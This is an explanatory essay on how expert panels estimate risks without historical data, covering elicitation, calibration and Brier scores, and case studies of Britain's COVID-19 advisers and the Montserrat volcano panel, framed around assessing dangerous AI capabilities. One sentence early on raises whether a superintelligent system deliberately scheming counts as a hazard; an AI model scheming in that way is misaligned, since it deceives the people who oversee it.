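# Expert advisory panels and risk estimates for new AI hazards

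## What a risk panel produces and how its estimates can be checked

An expert advisory panel on risk is a group of specialists whom a government, regulator or company asks how dangerous something is when records of past harm are too limited to show this. Volcanologists do this work when a volcano begins to erupt, and epidemiologists do it when a new virus spreads. In recent years, the same kind of question has come up about artificial intelligence. For example, testers may discover that a newly finished model can guide a beginner through laboratory work on a pathogen or find unknown flaws in widely used software. Somebody then has to decide within days or weeks whether to release the model. No data on injuries exist at that point, so the decision rests largely on expert judgement.

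Some panels only discuss the risks, while others use expert elicitation, a set procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from experts and combining them. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call elicitation essential for risks with no historical record. They also list its weaknesses: doing it rigorously takes a lot of work, outsiders can hardly validate the result, and experts have the same biases as everyone else, such as overrating a danger because they easily recall a recent, vivid failure.

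### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as a dangerous capability of an AI model. A risk combines the probability of a stated harm within a stated time with the size of that harm. The distinction comes from safety engineering, where ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product-safety standards, defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For AI, it is not settled what counts as a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their systems are safe, asks whether training a system towards a badly specified goal is a hazard in itself, or only when the system is superintelligent and schemes on purpose.

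Suppose a tester finds that a model can write working attack code against the control software of water utilities. That is a hazard. For harm to follow, somebody must want to attack a utility, get the model to cooperate, pick a target that runs the software and get past its operators, and the supply must then fail for long enough to hurt people. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose tracing such chains step by step, and Touzet and colleagues quote the formula they suggest for the likelihood:

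P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

The tester's result puts the first factor close to 1 but doesn't settle the other two, so analysts who agree completely about what the model can do may still reach very different estimates. In a hypothetical example, one analyst puts the chance of misuse within a year at 10% and the chance that misuse leads to serious harm at 5%, which gives 0.5%. Another puts them at 50% and 40%, which gives 20%, forty times the first estimate.

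The 20% would include any risk that exists without the model. If attackers without the model had a 15% chance of causing the same harm, the model would add five percentage points. Bengio and colleagues call this difference marginal risk.

Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates of AI risk mostly cover only the first factor. They write that capability scores are "input parameters to a risk model, not the output". Estimates stop there largely because a laboratory can run a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do under set conditions, in an afternoon, whereas the intentions of attackers and the alertness of operators are much harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues find that test results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk, and that for most AI risks, systematic data on the frequency and severity of harm remain limited. A panel therefore has to use judgement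 to get from test results to an estimate of risk.

### The forms an answer takes

The most useful answer a panel can give, when it is able to, is a probability, such as a 3% chance that a named harm happens before the end of next year. A minister can compare that with other risks, or multiply it by the size of the loss and compare the result with the cost of a safeguard. The probability states a degree of belief, which people can revise as evidence comes in. That is the usual reply to the old objection that a probability means nothing for an event that has never happened, because there are no similar cases to count. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, trace this objection back to Mill and Keynes. The more practical reply is that several hundred such estimates can be checked together, even if a single one may not be checkable.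 Mellers and colleagues report that their group's combined forecasts of one-off political events fell on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time.

A range shows how uncertain the experts are, but it can mean two things. "Between 1% and 10%" may describe one expert's uncertainty, or the spread between one expert who said 1% and another who said 10%. A reader who can't tell which it is won't know whether more research or more discussion among the experts would narrow it. For events without precedent, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, over point probabilities that suggest knowledge nobody has. In forecasting tournaments, however, the best performers' forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them to the nearest 10%, so the finer distinctions carried information. But those forecasts were about elections and negotiations, which have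 plenty of precedent. It is doubtful that the result applies to a first-of-its-kind attack, where the difference between 3% and 4% is probably noise.

A scenario is a calculation of what would follow from stated assumptions, with no claim about how likely they are. For example, it might estimate when hospitals would fill up if an infection doubled every three days and nobody changed their behaviour. An official can use this to plan beds or to see which assumption matters most. A scenario can mislead people who read it as a forecast. If its assumptions turn out to be false, the actual outcome gives little evidence of whether the calculation was sound.

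Many AI decisions depend on a verdict about a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said that stronger safeguards apply. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025, and several released new models that year with extra safeguards because their tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. A "could not rule out" verdict leads directly to an action, but it gives little information about the size of the risk, because an expert who thinks the chance of such help is 2% and one who thinks it is 60% can both agree with it. Almost nothing that happens afterwards would prove it wrong.

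A panel can also produce a worded consensus, a sentence that every member can accept. If members disagree, the panel may want ambiguous wording so that they can all agree to it. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, President Kennedy asked the joint chiefs of staff to assess the plan. They put its chances at roughly 30% and wrote that it had "a fair chance of success", which Kennedy allegedly took as more encouraging than they meant. Mellers and colleagues, who retell the episode, also cite research in which people translated such phrases into numbers. For the word "possible", the middle half of the answers could span as much as 43 percentage points. Interpretations also depend on the subject, and most people think "a good chance" of assault sounds more likely than "a good chance" of rain. American intelligence analysts now use seven standard phrases, each tied to a band of probabilities,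 which removes some of the ambiguity.

Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale by the risk analyst Paté-Cornell that ranks some of these forms. At the lowest level, an assessor only names the hazard. The next levels are the worst case, a plausible upper bound, a single best estimate, and a curve showing the chance that losses exceed each possible size. The top level is a family of such curves, whose spread shows how far the experts or data sources differ. A panel with two weeks and no data will not reach the top level, and a verdict that a model "could" help an attacker is at or near the bottom.

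### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) gives the general rule that events with a stated probability *p* should occur with relative frequency *p*. For ranges, the equivalent measure is interval coverage, the share of an expert's ranges that contain the true value. If an expert gives twenty ranges with 90% confidence in each, about eighteen should contain the true value. If only ten do, the ranges were too narrow and the expert was overconfident.

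A forecaster can get good coverage by giving uselessly wide ranges, such as zero to eight billion deaths from any future attack. Estimates should therefore also be checked for sharpness, meaning how narrow the ranges are or, for yes-or-no questions, how close the probabilities are to 0% or 100%. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend aiming for the greatest sharpness compatible with calibration. They show why calibration alone is not enough with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. One imaginary forecaster knew the current state of the weather and used it perfectly, another ignored it and always gave the long-run average, and two more made errors that cancelled out. A standard calibration check gave essentially the same clean result for all four.

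The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means the forecaster was certain of the wrong answer every time. For example, two forecasters, Anna and Ben, answer the same ten questions, five of which turn out yes. Anna says 50% for every question, while Ben says 80% for the first five and 20% for the rest.

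| Questions | Outcome | Anna says | Her squared error, each | Ben says | His squared error, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | yes | 50% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 5 | no | 50% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 6 to 9 | no | 50% | 0.25 | 20% | 0.04 |
| 10 | yes | 50% | 0.25 | 20% | 0.64 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.25** | | **0.16** |

Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated. Five of the ten events Anna put at 50% happened, as did four of the five Ben put at 80% and one of the five he put at 20%. But if the events were possible attacks and a regulator could guard against only five, Ben's forecasts would lead it to cover four of the five real attacks. Anna's would give it no reason to choose one over another, and a random choice would probably cover two or three.

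A third forecaster who sorted the questions exactly as Ben did, but said 100% and 0%, would score 0.20. That beats Anna and loses to Ben, because two confident mistakes cost a full point each. The score also rewards honesty. Someone who really believes 80% expects a score of 0.16 from saying so, and 0.20 from either exaggerating to 100% or hedging down to 60%. This was what Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was after. He worked at the United States Weather Bureau and wanted a scoring system that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they thought. In his own example of ten rain forecasts the forecaster scored 0.19, against 0.42 for someone who gave the average frequency of rain each time. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are double those on the scale above.)

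Brier scores and calibration checks work poorly for the rare disasters that risk panels worry about most. If an event happens once in a hundred cases, a forecaster who correctly says 1% every time gets an average Brier score of 0.0099, barely better than the 0.0100 for one who always says 0%. Checking calibration also takes many cases. Suppose an expert gives 1% to each of fifty independent dangers. The chance that none of them happens is about 60% if the expert is right, and still about 22% if the true figure is 3%. Years without a disaster are therefore weak evidence that a panel's low probabilities were right.

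### Combining judgements, and the superforecasters

A panel needs a way to combine its members' opinions into one. The members can discuss the question until they reach an answer they all accept. In the Delphi method, they give anonymous estimates in rounds and revise them after seeing the group's answers and reasons. Or the organisers can give more weight to experts with better past performance, for example on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know.

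Some organisers also bring in superforecasters, people who have no special knowledge of the subject but a measured record of accurate forecasts. The term comes from forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, ran between five university teams from 2011 to 2015. One question was who would become president of Russia in 2012. The Good Judgment Project won every year, collecting over a million forecasts on more than 500 events from thousands of volunteers. According to Mellers and colleagues, the project put the most accurate 2% into elite teams at the end of each year. The volunteers came through professional societies, alumni associations and word of mouth, and needed a bachelor's degree. They included a filmmaker and a retired pipe installer, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*.

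The superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions in later years, which suggests their early success was not just luck. Among thousands of guessers, a few will have a good year by chance, but they should fall back to the average in the next one. Working together in elite teams may also have helped the superforecasters. The Association for Psychological Science puts their advantage over career intelligence staff at almost 30%.

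To rank people at the end of a year, the project needed questions that had closed by then. A superforecaster's record therefore shows skill at judging whether a fairly familiar kind of event will happen fairly soon. Nobody knows whether that skill carries over to predicting an AI-assisted epidemic in the 2030s, and specialists on a panel usually have no comparable forecasting record.

### Estimates before outcomes

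Decisions about new AI hazards have to be made before there are outcomes to test the estimates against. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early can lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for proof can leave people exposed to serious harm. They add that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years.

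An AI model, unlike a bridge under inspection, may also change while the panel is assessing it. The developer can retrain it, connect it to new tools or let it use more computing power per answer, and any of these may give it abilities that the panel never saw. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. An estimate for the version tested in March may be out of date by June, so the panel should at least state which version it assessed. Touzet and colleagues conclude that assessors should keep revising their risk models as new tests and incidents come in. A standing body is better suited to this than a panel that meets once.

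A warning is also hard to check if it leads people to prevent the harm. If a panel estimates a 20% chance of serious misuse, the developer adds safeguards and no misuse occurs, the estimate may have been right or too high. A conditional forecast, which gives a probability on the assumption that something else has happened, helps a little. The panel can give one probability for release with the safeguards and another for release without them, but only the one that matches the actual release can be scored. Organisers can also ask about nearer events, such as whether a model will pass a named test by a given date, though this doesn't test the experts' estimate of serious misuse.

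An outsider judging a panel's work has to look at how the panel reached its answer as well as what happened afterwards. They need to know exactly what the sponsor asked, including which harm and what period the question covered, what evidence the panel had, and how long it took. They also need to know whether the panel stated its uncertainty in numbers, in words or not at all, who disputed its answer and on what grounds, and what eventually happened, if that is known yet.

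## Britain's pandemic advisers, 2020 to 2022

When COVID-19 reached Britain in early 2020, the government's scientific advisers had to estimate how fast a new virus was spreading and what might slow it, with poor data and often only days to answer. Most of this work went through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel the government convenes for a particular crisis. It sat for longer than in any previous crisis. In *Volume II* of her report as chair of the public inquiry into the pandemic, Hallett (2025) counts 105 SAGE meetings between January 2020 and February 2022, with more than 350 scientists taking part or contributing.

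### From several models to one statement

Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, co-chaired SAGE. Most of the outside participants were academics, who generally worked unpaid. Civil servants could attend as observers and ask for clarification, but they did not take part in the scientific debate. SAGE's estimates of how the epidemic would develop came from SPI-M-O (the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling, Operational), a subgroup of university modellers.

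An epidemic model starts from assumptions, such as how long people stay infectious and how many others they meet, and calculates how infections, hospital admissions and deaths would change over time. The universities built and ran these models themselves. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, recalls that five people at Imperial College London worked on his team's first analysis of the outbreak in Wuhan, and about 80 staff and students were contributing by mid-March. Smaller groups could not expand this quickly. According to *Chapter 5* (2023), the modelling chapter of an official technical report for future chief medical officers and scientific advisers, this made it hard at first to check one group's results against several others. So the checking was probably weakest when it mattered most, in the weeks before the first lockdown.

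SPI-M-O produced several kinds of output, which relied to different degrees on assumptions about the future. One was an estimate of R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

| Output | Period covered | What it assumed about policy and behaviour | What the group did with the different models |
|---|---|---|---|
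| Estimate of R | Transmission two to three weeks earlier | Nothing about the future | Combined them statistically from about May 2020 |
| Short-term forecast | About two weeks ahead | Almost nothing, because the people concerned already had the infection | Combined them |
| Medium-term projection | Three to six weeks ahead | Transmission would continue at its current rate | Combined them statistically |
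| Long-range scenario | Several weeks to months ahead | Whatever the modellers or officials specified | Compared them without combining the numbers |

For the first few months, the modellers discussed their estimates of R and agreed on a range. From about May 2020 they used a statistical method to combine estimates from at least three models, and often more than ten, giving each model equal weight. *Chapter 5* acknowledges that other weightings might be better in future. Equal weighting is simple and makes it hard to accuse the modellers of favouritism, but it gives a team with a good record no more influence than one with a poor record.

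When one team's result differed from the rest, the other teams asked whether the difference came from the data or the assumptions. Members said "Tell me why I'm wrong" so often that they shortened it to TMWIW, according to *A consensus of evidence*, Medley's account of chairing the group. If an unusual result survived this questioning, the group took it into account when deciding how much confidence to place in its conclusion. Medley calls this comparison of models a form of peer review. It could catch a coding error or an odd assumption in one model, but it was less likely to catch an assumption that all the teams shared.

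The modelling group's main output was a consensus statement of a few pages. The modellers supplied the scientific content, but civil servants in the group's secretariat wrote most of the text, for other civil servants. SAGE then considered the statement alongside evidence on virology, medicine and behaviour, and recorded its own consensus in short minutes. Both groups were following a recommendation from the official review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic that ministers receive one unified statement of scientific advice.

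The minutes gave numerical ranges for some quantities, such as R, and expressed other uncertainties in words. On 17 September 2020, SAGE had "high confidence" that hospital admissions were clearly rising and "moderate confidence" that R was higher than the latest estimate. The Government Office for Science, which supports SAGE, cites these minutes in its closing submission to the inquiry as an example of well-expressed uncertainty. The warning to ministers was correct, but a minister deciding how many hospital beds to prepare would have needed a number with a range.

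Vallance and Whitty often went straight from SAGE to COBR, the government's crisis committee, and gave the advice in person before the written minutes arrived. Whitty described this as telling ministers both the mid-point of scientific opinion and the spread around it. Ferguson, one of the best-known modellers, had no meetings or discussions with ministers during the pandemic. Ministers' grasp of the uncertainty therefore depended heavily on how Vallance and Whitty explained it. Between March and May 2020, the government also set up new ministerial groups, and Vallance could not always see how scientific advice was reaching them.

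### January to 23 March 2020

Vallance asked officials to monitor the outbreak on 3 January 2020 and called a precautionary SAGE meeting for 22 January. By 29 January, COBR had adopted a "reasonable worst-case scenario" of more than 800,000 deaths, a planning figure for an epidemic that nobody tried to slow. By the end of February the advisers had revised it to just over 500,000.

SPI-M-O produced a statement on possible measures on 3 February 2020, and SAGE discussed further modelling on 4 and 13 February. On 25 February, SAGE considered a package of measures that, judging by experience abroad, had a realistic chance of reducing R to about 1. It said more research was unlikely to change its conclusions soon, so ministers would have to decide using the evidence they had. Nobody had yet settled when to introduce the measures identified by then, which, according to the Government Office for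 Science, came close to what people later called a lockdown.

The timing depended on the doubling time, the number of days infections take to double. In mid-March, SAGE was still working with a figure of five to six days, but its minutes of 23 March put it at about three. The effect of this difference grows quickly, because over *t* days infections multiply by 2 to the power *t*/*d*, where *d* is the doubling time.

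| | Doubling every 5.5 days | Doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over 7 days | 2.4 times | 5 times |
| Growth over 14 days | 6 times | 25 times |
| Time until infections are ten times as high | 18 days | 10 days |

By 12 March, Britain had reported 590 cases and 10 deaths, though the true number of infections was already much higher. After another fortnight, there would have been about 3,400 reported cases if they had doubled every five and a half days, and about 15,000 if they had doubled every three. Whitty told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people could not really grasp how such small numbers would become very large in an extremely short time.

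In the week before 16 March 2020, the advisers realised that Britain's epidemic was further along than they had thought. They saw how far the data lagged behind events, hospitals and GPs were finding more cases than expected, and modelling with health service data showed that intensive care would run out of room without urgent action. On 14 March, Prime Minister Boris Johnson met a few aides in Downing Street. A new strategy took shape that weekend, according to the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. The Government Office for Science disputes this and says that ministers accelerated an existing plan. On 16 March the government advised people to isolate if they were ill and to avoid social contact. It ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

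Vallance later said the advisers had been "flying blind" to a significant extent, and accepted that SAGE had tried to be too precise about the best time to introduce each measure. The second admission matters more for other panels, because they can always state their uncertainty, even when they can't get better data. If SAGE had presented the doubling time as anywhere between three and six days, ministers could have seen that a tenfold rise might be only ten days away. Planning the timing precisely made sense only if the six-day figure was right.

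### How well experts knew what they did not know

Consensus statements made up mostly of text are difficult to score. A survey unconnected with SAGE's meetings tested British experts more directly. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 UK experts, nearly all of them between 7 and 12 April 2020. For each of four questions, the experts gave a best estimate and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. The researchers put the same questions to 2,086 members of the public and tested their numeracy.

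| Question | Experts' median estimate | Outcome | Experts whose range contained the outcome | Highly numerate members of the public whose range did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by the end of 2020 | 30,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 16% |
| UK infections by the end of 2020 | 4 million | 6.4 million | 40% | 12% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide | 10 | 4.55 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | 9.5 | 11.8 | 57% | 27% |

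The experts were clearly overconfident. Their ranges should have contained three of the four correct answers on average, but contained only 1.8. Their median estimate of deaths was less than half the actual number. They still did better than the most numerate quarter of the public, whose ranges contained an average of only 0.7 correct answers.

The result may not apply to SAGE. Recchia and colleagues recruited through social media and counted anyone in a relevant occupation as an expert, so the sample had 65 statisticians but only 19 epidemiologists. The experts had little incentive to be careful and had presumably not run a model before answering. For three of the questions, the outcome was an estimate that relied on Imperial College's later figures for how deadly the virus was. Four questions about one epidemic are also a weak test of calibration, since one wrong idea about its course could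 make several answers wrong.

In the United States, McAndrew and Reich surveyed specialists in modelling infectious disease every week from February to May 2020. Recchia and colleagues compared some of the answers with later counts. In mid-March, when the country had recorded fewer than 100 deaths, 18 experts gave a combined estimate of 195,000 deaths by the end of the year, with an 80% range that reached 1.2 million. In early May the combined median was 256,000, with a range from 118,000 to 1.2 million. The final count for 2020 was 379,705, nearly twice the March estimate and about one and a half times the May one.

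The central estimates were too low, but the final count fell within both ranges. The estimates were a useful warning in March, when deaths were still few, although a range whose top is ten times its bottom is little help to a hospital planner. In May, forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, gave a narrower range of 120,000 to 460,000, which also contained the final count. Their median of 197,000 was further from that count than the experts' median.

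The same American experts did worse on some forecasts made only a week ahead. Their 80% range for reported cases on 29 March was 10,500 to 81,500, but the count was 139,061, higher than 15 of the 18 experts had thought likely. Still, the combined 90% ranges contained the reported number in all thirteen weeks of the series. No single expert consistently beat the combined forecast, and giving more weight to experts with better records did not significantly improve it. An equal-weighted average looks like a reasonable default for a panel with no time to build up records of its members' accuracy.

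### Scenarios read as forecasts

SPI-M-O's longer-range work consisted of scenarios meant to show what would happen if, for example, people halved their contacts or a vaccine prevented two thirds of hospital admissions. The modellers had to assume how people would behave and what the government would do. For much of 2020 the government told them little about its plans, and Medley writes that they sometimes had to guess.

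Ministers and the public often took the results as predictions. In autumn 2020, four modelling groups prepared scenarios for a new worst case, and many news outlets concentrated on the most pessimistic of the four. The confusion arose partly from how officials put their questions. *Chapter 5* reports that in early requests to SPI-M-O, officials tended to ask what would happen next, and that policymakers found comfort in a line on a graph. The modellers' graphs also made it harder to tell forecasts from projections, because they showed a medium-term projection as one continuous line. The first two weeks were close to a true forecast, since most of the people who would enter hospital in that time already had the virus, but the rest depended on the assumption that nothing would change.

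Medley says the medium-term projections generally proved reliable, although he gives no figures and was judging his own group's work. They were most useful in autumn 2020, when they showed that hospital admissions in England could match or exceed the spring peak if nothing changed. They were less reliable when policy changed often or a wave was about to change direction.

The clearest dispute over scenarios concerned the Omicron variant, which emerged in November 2021. In December, modellers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine published scenarios in which roughly 25,000 to 75,000 people in England would die by the end of April 2022 unless the government added to the restrictions it had already announced. England added no further restrictions, and recorded deaths were close to the bottom of that range. Critics saw the scenarios as another exaggerated forecast.

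The scenarios varied how well Omicron escaped immunity and how well boosters worked, but they assumed it was as severe as the Delta variant. Omicron turned out to be milder. Early reports from South Africa had suggested this, but *Chapter 5* maintains that nobody could tell whether Britain would see the same, because South Africa's population was younger and had a different history of infection and vaccination. Planning for the severe case was therefore reasonable. Hallett, in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, concludes that the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants.

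That defence doesn't fully answer the critics. If every scenario makes the same pessimistic assumption, the lowest line on the graph looks like the best case when it isn't. An official who sees deaths ranging from 25,000 to 75,000 will naturally take this as the range of what may happen. The modellers could have avoided this by adding a scenario with a milder virus, even one they thought unlikely. Experts could also have given a rough probability that Omicron was as severe as Delta. This would have given ministers some idea of how much weight to put on the scenarios, and others could have checked the estimate within weeks.

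Scenarios were more useful in early 2021, when the government was planning how to end the third lockdown. It explained what it wanted to achieve, and the modellers looked for the assumptions that most affected the outcome. These were how well vaccines worked and how people behaved. Nobody could yet know either, so SAGE advised leaving about five weeks between steps to let ministers see the effect of one in the data before taking the next.

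### Groupthink, secrecy and the limits of advice

In October 2021, the House of Commons health and science committees published a joint report on the early response to the pandemic. They thought the close agreement between ministers and official scientists on a gradual approach was a sign of groupthink, and that both had been too slow to learn from East Asian countries that were suppressing the virus.

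The advisers rejected the charge of groupthink. The Government Office for Science pointed to SAGE's habit of challenging assumptions and to testimony from many participants about vigorous debate. Medley writes that he had to guard against groupthink, but that stopping competition between the modellers from wrecking the consensus was just as big a problem. This shows that the teams argued about their results, but it is weaker evidence that anyone challenged the plan they all had in mind. The BBC reported that Vallance told the inquiry the scientists had been "wrong" to think that measures short of a lockdown could produce a manageable wave over the summer. Medley concedes that one can always argue that SPI-M-O's approaches were too similar to overcome this kind of shared uncertainty.

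In May 2020, David King, a former government chief scientific adviser, launched Independent SAGE with other scientists as a public alternative to SAGE. It discussed the evidence in online public meetings and argued for stronger measures to drive infections down. Ferguson, by contrast, thinks advisers should explain the likely effects of each policy without campaigning for one, because they have no more democratic right to decide than anyone else and because ministers may stop trusting those who do. He accepts that other scientists feel a moral duty to speak out when time is short. Independent SAGE could openly recommend policies, which was outside SAGE's role. Both kinds of group can be useful, provided readers know which they are hearing from.

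Secrecy made SAGE's early advice harder to challenge. SAGE did not routinely publish its advice until 29 May 2020, more than two months after the first lockdown began. By then it was too late for outsiders to help with the estimate of the doubling time, which another statistician could have checked in an afternoon. The Government Office for Science now agrees that publication is the best protection against groupthink. It also notes that most other advice to ministers, including economic advice, stayed private, which probably made the scientific advice seem more decisive than it was.

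The advisers most often replied to criticism by saying that they advise and ministers decide. Events later in 2020 provide good evidence for this. In June, SAGE estimated that standing one metre apart carried two to ten times the risk of standing two metres apart. Ministers relaxed the rule to one metre after weighing the economic cost, a judgement SAGE had no authority to make. In July, they announced a subsidy for restaurant meals without consulting SAGE or Vallance. In October, Vallance warned that a planned system of regional restrictions would probably lead to more cases. The government went ahead, and a second national lockdown followed in November.

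The reply that ministers decided the timing is less convincing for early March 2020. They did decide it, but they relied on the panel's estimate of the epidemic's doubling time, which was far too long. A panel can be responsible for the estimates it supplies even when others make the decision.

### The Inquiry's findings and the government's response

Hallett's inquiry published its Module 2 report on these decisions on 20 November 2025. It concluded that the four governments of the United Kingdom had done "too little, too late", and Hallett called February 2020 a lost month. She credited SAGE with providing high-quality advice at extreme pace. She also found that SAGE had been held back by the breadth and length of its task, the government's failure to state clear objectives, and ministers' constant claim to be "following the science". That phrase gave the false impression that SAGE was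 making the decisions, and some of its scientists received abuse and threats.

The report criticised some of the advice. It found that the policy of containing the virus had failed by 12 March 2020, but the experts did not recommend a change because they didn't know how widely the virus was spreading. Pym summarises the finding in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* and adds that Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to give up on containment.

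The most widely quoted finding, from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), was that modelling shows a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020 would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. Hallett put the reduction at 48%, which implies about 25,000 people would still have died in the first wave. The inquiry rejected the criticism that the governments should not have imposed a lockdown at all. It also found that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

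The estimate of 23,000 is itself a hypothetical scenario, and it is lower than a simple calculation would give. If infections had kept doubling every three days, a lockdown a week earlier would have started with 80% fewer infections. The estimated 48% reduction in deaths corresponds to slightly less than one doubling in that week. One likely reason for the difference is that many people had already cut their contacts after 16 March, so a lockdown on that date would have had less growth to prevent.

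The number is an estimate that depends on an assumption about how people would have complied with a lockdown ordered when fewer had died, and it covers only the period up to 1 July. Medley, writing before the inquiry reported, accepted that earlier restrictions of the same kind and length would have prevented more deaths in the first wave, but said that a smaller first wave would have made later waves more likely and larger. He concluded that science cannot determine whether the lockdown came too late, since this depends on what people value as well as on the number of deaths. The Government Office for Science objected more generally to judging old decisions with later knowledge, and observed that most witnesses who wanted earlier measures were talking about days, not weeks. These points don't show that the estimate is too high, but they mean that it can't establish how many lives an earlier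 lockdown would have saved over the whole pandemic.

The government replied in March 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*. It broadly accepted the recommendations on advisory groups but made several of its promises conditional.

The inquiry wanted the Government Office for Science to keep a register of experts for many kinds of emergency and to refresh it regularly through open calls for applications. The office already had a register and promised to improve its selection methods during 2026. It described open calls only as a longer-term ambition, because of the work of assessing applicants. It also wants to stay free to find people quickly in an unexpected crisis. This is sensible, but choosing people quickly usually means choosing those the organisers already know, so the register would do most for diversity if officials filled it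 before an emergency.

The inquiry asked governments to publish technical advice and the minutes of expert groups "at the earliest opportunity", with exceptions for matters such as national security. The government said SAGE would publish "as and when appropriate" and would try to do so as soon as practicable. It reserved the right to withhold advice if releasing it could cause harm, after considering factors that include public opinion. A future government could use that wording to delay publication when outside checking would be most useful.

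The inquiry also recommended standard terms for advisers, covering their role, payment for long absences from their normal jobs, and help with security and wellbeing. In a press survey of SAGE participants and members of related groups in late 2021, three quarters said they had received significant abuse. The government said it already offered wellbeing services and security advice, and promised to review its terms by 2027. It will also write guidance on when to compensate universities and companies whose staff spend long periods on SAGE, but it has not committed to paying the advisers themselves.

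## The volcano panel on Montserrat

The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, began to erupt in July 1995 after about 400 years of quiet. The scientists advising the authorities faced some of the same problems as SAGE: the danger changed quickly, and officials needed answers before the data were clear. But from the first weeks they estimated the probabilities of specific events, and their formal risk assessments used the same method for more than 17 years, starting in 1997. Many of their forecasts can therefore be compared with what the volcano did.

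About 12,000 people lived on the island. The greatest danger to them came from pyroclastic flows, fast avalanches of hot ash and gas that kill almost everyone in their path. These can form when a column of erupted ash falls back to the ground, or when a dome of stiff lava over the vent collapses. In June 1997, a flow killed nineteen people inside the zone the authorities had closed. The eruption also destroyed the main town, Plymouth, and by 2014 just over 4,000 people lived on Montserrat.

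### Why the scientists turned to numbers

Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, traces the method to a failure on the nearby island of Guadeloupe. When a volcano there became restless in 1976, the authorities evacuated many people for several months to avoid a repeat of 1902, when an eruption on Martinique killed as many as 29,000 people. But the expected eruption on Guadeloupe never came. The scientists had argued publicly during the crisis, and afterwards many people, including other scientists, attacked their advice.

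In 1994, Aspinall and his colleague Gordon Woo proposed that volcanologists use a formal procedure to collect their opinions in a crisis. They suggested the classical model, a form of expert elicitation that Roger Cooke and others at Delft University of Technology had developed for the European Space Agency. The eruption that began on Montserrat in 1995 gave scientists there a reason to try it.

The monitoring team held its first elicitations in August and September 1995. It put the results on an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever the volcano could behave in different ways, with a probability on each branch. Members gave their estimates semi-confidentially, which Aspinall thinks made it easier to be honest about life-or-death questions. Local technicians also took part, and they often knew the eruption better than visiting scientists did. A traditional team would probably have ignored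 their views.

After the deaths in June 1997 and a series of violent explosions, a Risk Assessment Panel took on the wider question of how much danger people faced. According to the Montserrat Volcano Observatory, the first full assessment began at a meeting in Antigua from 2 to 5 December 1997, and scientists and risk specialists continued it in Britain and on Montserrat. By 2003, a standing Scientific Advisory Committee, also appointed by the British government, had replaced the panel.

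### From probabilities to closed zones

In *Risk assessment case history*, Aspinall and Wadge (2015) summarise their longer review of this work from 1997 to 2011 and update it to 2014. The committee usually met every six months. Members looked at the observatory's latest data, compared the volcano with similar ones and studied computer models of pyroclastic flows. They then estimated the probabilities of 10 to 30 scenarios, such as a large dome collapse or a sideways blast, usually for the next 12 months. They kept the list short because the process was tiring.

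Analysts fed these probabilities, with their uncertainty, into a Monte Carlo simulation. This is a computer program that plays out many possible futures, drawing at random from the experts' ranges each time, and counts the people who would die in each. The inputs included census data on how many people lived in each area. The committee reported the results in several forms:

| What the committee reported | What it told officials and residents |
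|---|---|
| Overall statement | Whether risk in the populated area had risen, fallen or stayed the same |
| Individual risk | The chance that a person living in a given area would be killed by the volcano in a year, such as 1 in 1,000 |
| Occupational risk | The extra risk to people working under stated conditions in a given area |
| Societal risk | A curve showing the chance of at least 1, 10, 100 or any other number of deaths |

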